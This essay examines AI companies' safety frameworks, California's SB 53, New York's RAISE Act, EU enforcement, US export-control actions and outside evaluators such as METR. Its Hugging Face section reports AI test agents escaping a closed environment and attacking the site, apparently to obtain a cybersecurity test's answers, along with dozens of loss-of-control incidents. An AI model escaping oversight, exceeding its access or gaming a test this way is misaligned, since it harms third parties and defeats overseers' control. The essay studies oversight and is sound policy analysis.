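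The second reason is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. Anthropic argues in its policy that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would lose customers, influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if much of the industry adopts them.

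Critics answer that a promise does not bind anyone if its author can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people who would have to order a pause can therefore propose removing the rule that requires it, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Other companies also have less reason to trust a company's next promise if it dropped the last one when it became hard to keep. Vague wording can have a similar effect without any revision. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version's clearer structure but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

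The critics are right that these frameworks don't bind companies as a contract or a law does. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made its pledge with no exception for them, and it concedes in its current policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". But revising a public promise exposes a company to criticism. Anthropic gave notice of the change, and it publishes the old versions and a list of changes, so critics can count the days between a revision and a release. A company that secretly planned to ignore its pledge would have done more harm than one that withdrew it and gave its reasons.

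Anthropic's revision closely resembles Harvard Medical School's decision in 1962 to replace the Army's contract clause with its own statement. Both institutions replaced a firm requirement with one that left more to their own judgment, and did so before the original requirement had visibly stopped any work. In both cases the people asking for flexibility had thought harder about the dangers than most of their colleagues. Henry Beecher, who drafted Harvard's statement, went on to expose unethical research, and Anthropic published more about its own risks after its revision than it had before.

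Harvard needed the Army's consent, but Anthropic had written its own pledge, so it had no sponsor to persuade. In this respect, Anthropic's position protected the public less than Harvard's, because the Army had the chance to refuse.

The argument about competitors is much stronger for AI, however. If Harvard had accepted the clause, its patients would have gained a right to refuse experiments whatever other hospitals did, and patients elsewhere would have been no worse off. An AI company that pauses protects the public only from its own models, not from its competitors'. How far this excuses a company for not pausing depends on the factual question of whether a less careful rival would take its place, and the company has an obvious interest in concluding that one would.

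Harvard also objected to the Army's rule itself, whereas Anthropic still recommends that all AI companies adopt its stricter measures at the same time. Amodei has asked Congress to require companies to assess their risks, admit outside evaluators and limit how fast they advance.

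## Law and outside inspection behind the frameworks, 2025 to 2026

No American law made AI companies keep the promises in their safety frameworks until California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York has passed a similar law, and since August the European Union has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models. The US government has also forced two models off the market, without any law written for that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside inspectors in.

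### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include AI that helps create biological weapons, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own or evades human control (Fortune, 2026). Companies may revise their frameworks, but they must publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason (PolicyRisk).

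If a company breaks its own framework, only the state attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For the smallest company that has to publish a framework, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, though repeated violations could cost several times that.

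California relies mainly on the companies and their staff to report breaches. If unauthorised access to a model or a loss of control causes injury or damage, the company generally has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law, so outside critics can't read them.

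The law also protects some employees who report dangers, and they can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Steptoe. But late amendments removed contractors and narrowed which employees qualify, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An employee in the position of Peter Buxtun, who had no part in the Tuskegee study he exposed, might not qualify.

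### The first complaints

In February 2026, the Midas Project, which had also checked whether companies kept their Seoul promises, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

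A second complaint, in September, is easier for outsiders to check. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to Midas that framework does not cover loss of control.

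OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and described the new document as explaining how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements. It may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that would be a weak defence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York requires companies to publish the results of their risk assessments, and that California requires identical reports. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it adopted them only on paper, which SB 53 allows the state to penalize.

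California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known AI incident of 2026 fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they gained access to five customer datasets.

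State officials found that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which may explain the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

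California sued OpenAI anyway, on 16 November, under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

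OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

No court has tested the allegations. But during the investigation, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, about three times the 27 it had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta obtained the figure even though, by his account, the company answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The researchers who scored the White House commitments could not have found it, because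 it did not appear in public documents.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, for example one for every customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests models, and either could cost it much more than the fines.

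### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 makes a company's framework binding by penalizing departures from it. Unfair competition law can apply to any public statement, including a voluntary one, because a business that misdescribes its safeguards may be deceiving its customers. Under both laws, prosecutors use the company's own statements against it, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to make fewer and vaguer statements. OpenAI might reasonably conclude from the September complaint that it should drop the risk tiers, and SB 53 would let it do so if it published a reason.

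OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a framework written for regulators alongside the voluntary one. This lets a company put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and keep the legal one modest. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. The timing is only weak evidence of a link, since Anthropic gave other reasons and already had a separate compliance framework.

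So far, though, the legal documents cover more dangers than the voluntary ones. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. OpenAI's includes harmful manipulation, although the company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The law seems to have led companies to write about more dangers, while letting them decide how much to promise on each.

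The US health department had to approve each university's written assurance before funding research there, whereas California does not approve AI companies' frameworks, so a company can publish a weak framework and follow it fully.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check those disclosures. This is a good argument for letting the first frameworks differ, but it depends on the state being able to do the checking. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

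### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It requires the same frameworks and reports as SB 53. At the December signing, Hochul's office gave the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

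The main difference is that New York is creating an office to run it inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make rules as well as enforce them. The department may therefore be able to respond to a gap like the one the Hugging Face attack exposed without waiting for new legislation. The public can also report incidents to the office, which matters because the company under attack noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did.

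The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a way to meet these duties. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but companies that do not sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

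For the first year the AI Office could only deal with companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

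Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will decide whether companies treat the code as serious obligations or as a gesture. No fine against a model developer under these powers is publicly known. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, since the office is supposed to start by requesting documents and escalate from there.

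### Federal control without a licensing law

The strongest American intervention, an executive order on AI and security that President Trump signed in June 2026, did not enforce any company's promises. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

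But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action against Fable 5 as a ban on its use by foreigners. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic restored its models on 1 July.

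Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the administration's "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" calls the result licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security could still be right about the law, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks has good reason to cooperate even if it would win in court.

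These episodes are the clearest cases in which someone outside an AI company stopped or delayed a release. They are much weaker as a model for enforcing safety standards, because nobody outside the government could tell which standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak Amazon found apparently prompted the action, and criticises the government for having no formal tests or agreed thresholds. It also suggests that the administration's bad relations with Anthropic may have played a part.

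The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. The Pentagon had made a similar mistake by keeping the Wilson memorandum secret. Developers who take part presumably know more about the framework than many military researchers knew about the memorandum, but the public cannot tell whether the government applies the framework fairly. The NSA also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, because it spies on foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones.

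### Anthropic's draft bill

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute, and Anthropic has drafted one. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators of AI models would not need a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

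Anthropic's draft would have given the government a power that SB 53 does not give California, and having to persuade a judge would have protected companies from arbitrary decisions like the one in June. But the draft would have put the burden of proof on the government, whereas the 1966 grant condition put it on the researcher. A model could therefore have gone on sale even if nobody knew enough about it. Proving that a catastrophe was imminent would have been especially hard for a new model, when the company holds most of the evidence.

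### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside evaluators could reduce that disadvantage. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training methods. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

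METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, they may not stay safe as they improve. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

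In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of these assessors can stop a release. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails on this point, because an examiner works for an agency that can penalize the bank. METR can only publish what it finds or withhold its approval. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their own inspectors, and no law requires either company to keep them.

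METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An assessor that depended on a company's fees would have more to lose by criticising it. There are also personal ties, because few people know the subject well. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, respectively.

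### Compared with the grant condition of 1966

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can impose or withhold | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service policy, 1966 | A committee of the investigator's colleagues | Federal grants | Yes, if it depended on a grant |
| SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | State officials | Civil penalties | No direct power over releases |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Fines and orders to reduce risk | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
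| US federal practice, 2026 | The NSA-led group and the Commerce Department | Permission to serve foreign users | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | A public report, with narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations | Public reports, subject to redaction and requests for delay | No |

The new inspectors are in some ways better placed than the first review committees. They don't need the goodwill of colleagues at the same institution, and they publish their conclusions, as the 1973 panel had wanted hospital committees to do. The 1969 committee's reasoning on Tuskegee became public only after the scandal, whereas critics could read METR's reasoning if it approved something equally indefensible.

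A study could not get a grant without review by the early committees, which gave them a power that METR lacks, though they used it weakly. A company may release an AI model unless an official intervenes, and a state prosecutor must show after the release that the company broke the law.

The inspectors and the laws could still strengthen each other. If METR reported that Anthropic had not followed its compliance framework, California's attorney general could use the finding in a case under SB 53. The nuclear industry's plant safety institute gained some of its influence this way. New York's law will require companies to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but not to hire any.

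### What could replace the funder

The largest AI companies raise money from investors and customers, so no government agency can threaten them as the Public Health Service threatened universities.

Liability is the substitute that people are now testing most actively. On 12 November 2026, four days before California's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair competition law. The groups want a court order, not damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

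If courts treat such warnings as admissions, executives will have a reason to stop making them. The suits do show that harm from AI is sometimes easier to trace than it seemed. Hugging Face could identify the attack and the company responsible. Tracing a biological weapon to a particular model would be much harder, and a lawsuit after an attack would be of little use to the victims.

Insurers could demand inspections as a condition of cover, before any harm occurs, and they would want the inspections to be good because their own money would be at stake. But according to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Insurers are more likely to influence how companies prevent ordinary break-ins than the disasters that safety frameworks were written for.

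Customers could refuse to buy a model that no outsider had assessed. OpenAI has proposed that government purchasing depend on safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule needs tests and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. A government that wants the product may also give way, as the Army did with Harvard in 1962.

Computing power looks more like the radioisotopes that gave the Atomic Energy Commission leverage over hospitals, since a company cannot train a frontier model without huge numbers of advanced chips. But chips work for years, while many isotopes decay within days or weeks, so a researcher who broke the rules soon needed a new supply. A government could get closer to the Commission's position by regulating companies that rent out computing power, because they can cut off a customer at any time. That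 would do less to restrain a developer with its own data centres, such as Google. The companies that sell chips and computing power also have a financial interest in the work continuing.

Market access is the closest existing equivalent to a federal grant. The June withdrawal showed how quickly it can influence a company that wants to sell abroad, and the EU can threaten the same loss under published rules, along with a fine large enough to matter. This leverage doesn't work on models that anyone can download, because a regulator cannot recall copies already on people's computers. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House left such models out of its framework. The advanced ones include Kimi K3 and Qwen from China, whose developers have little reason to volunteer for American inspection.
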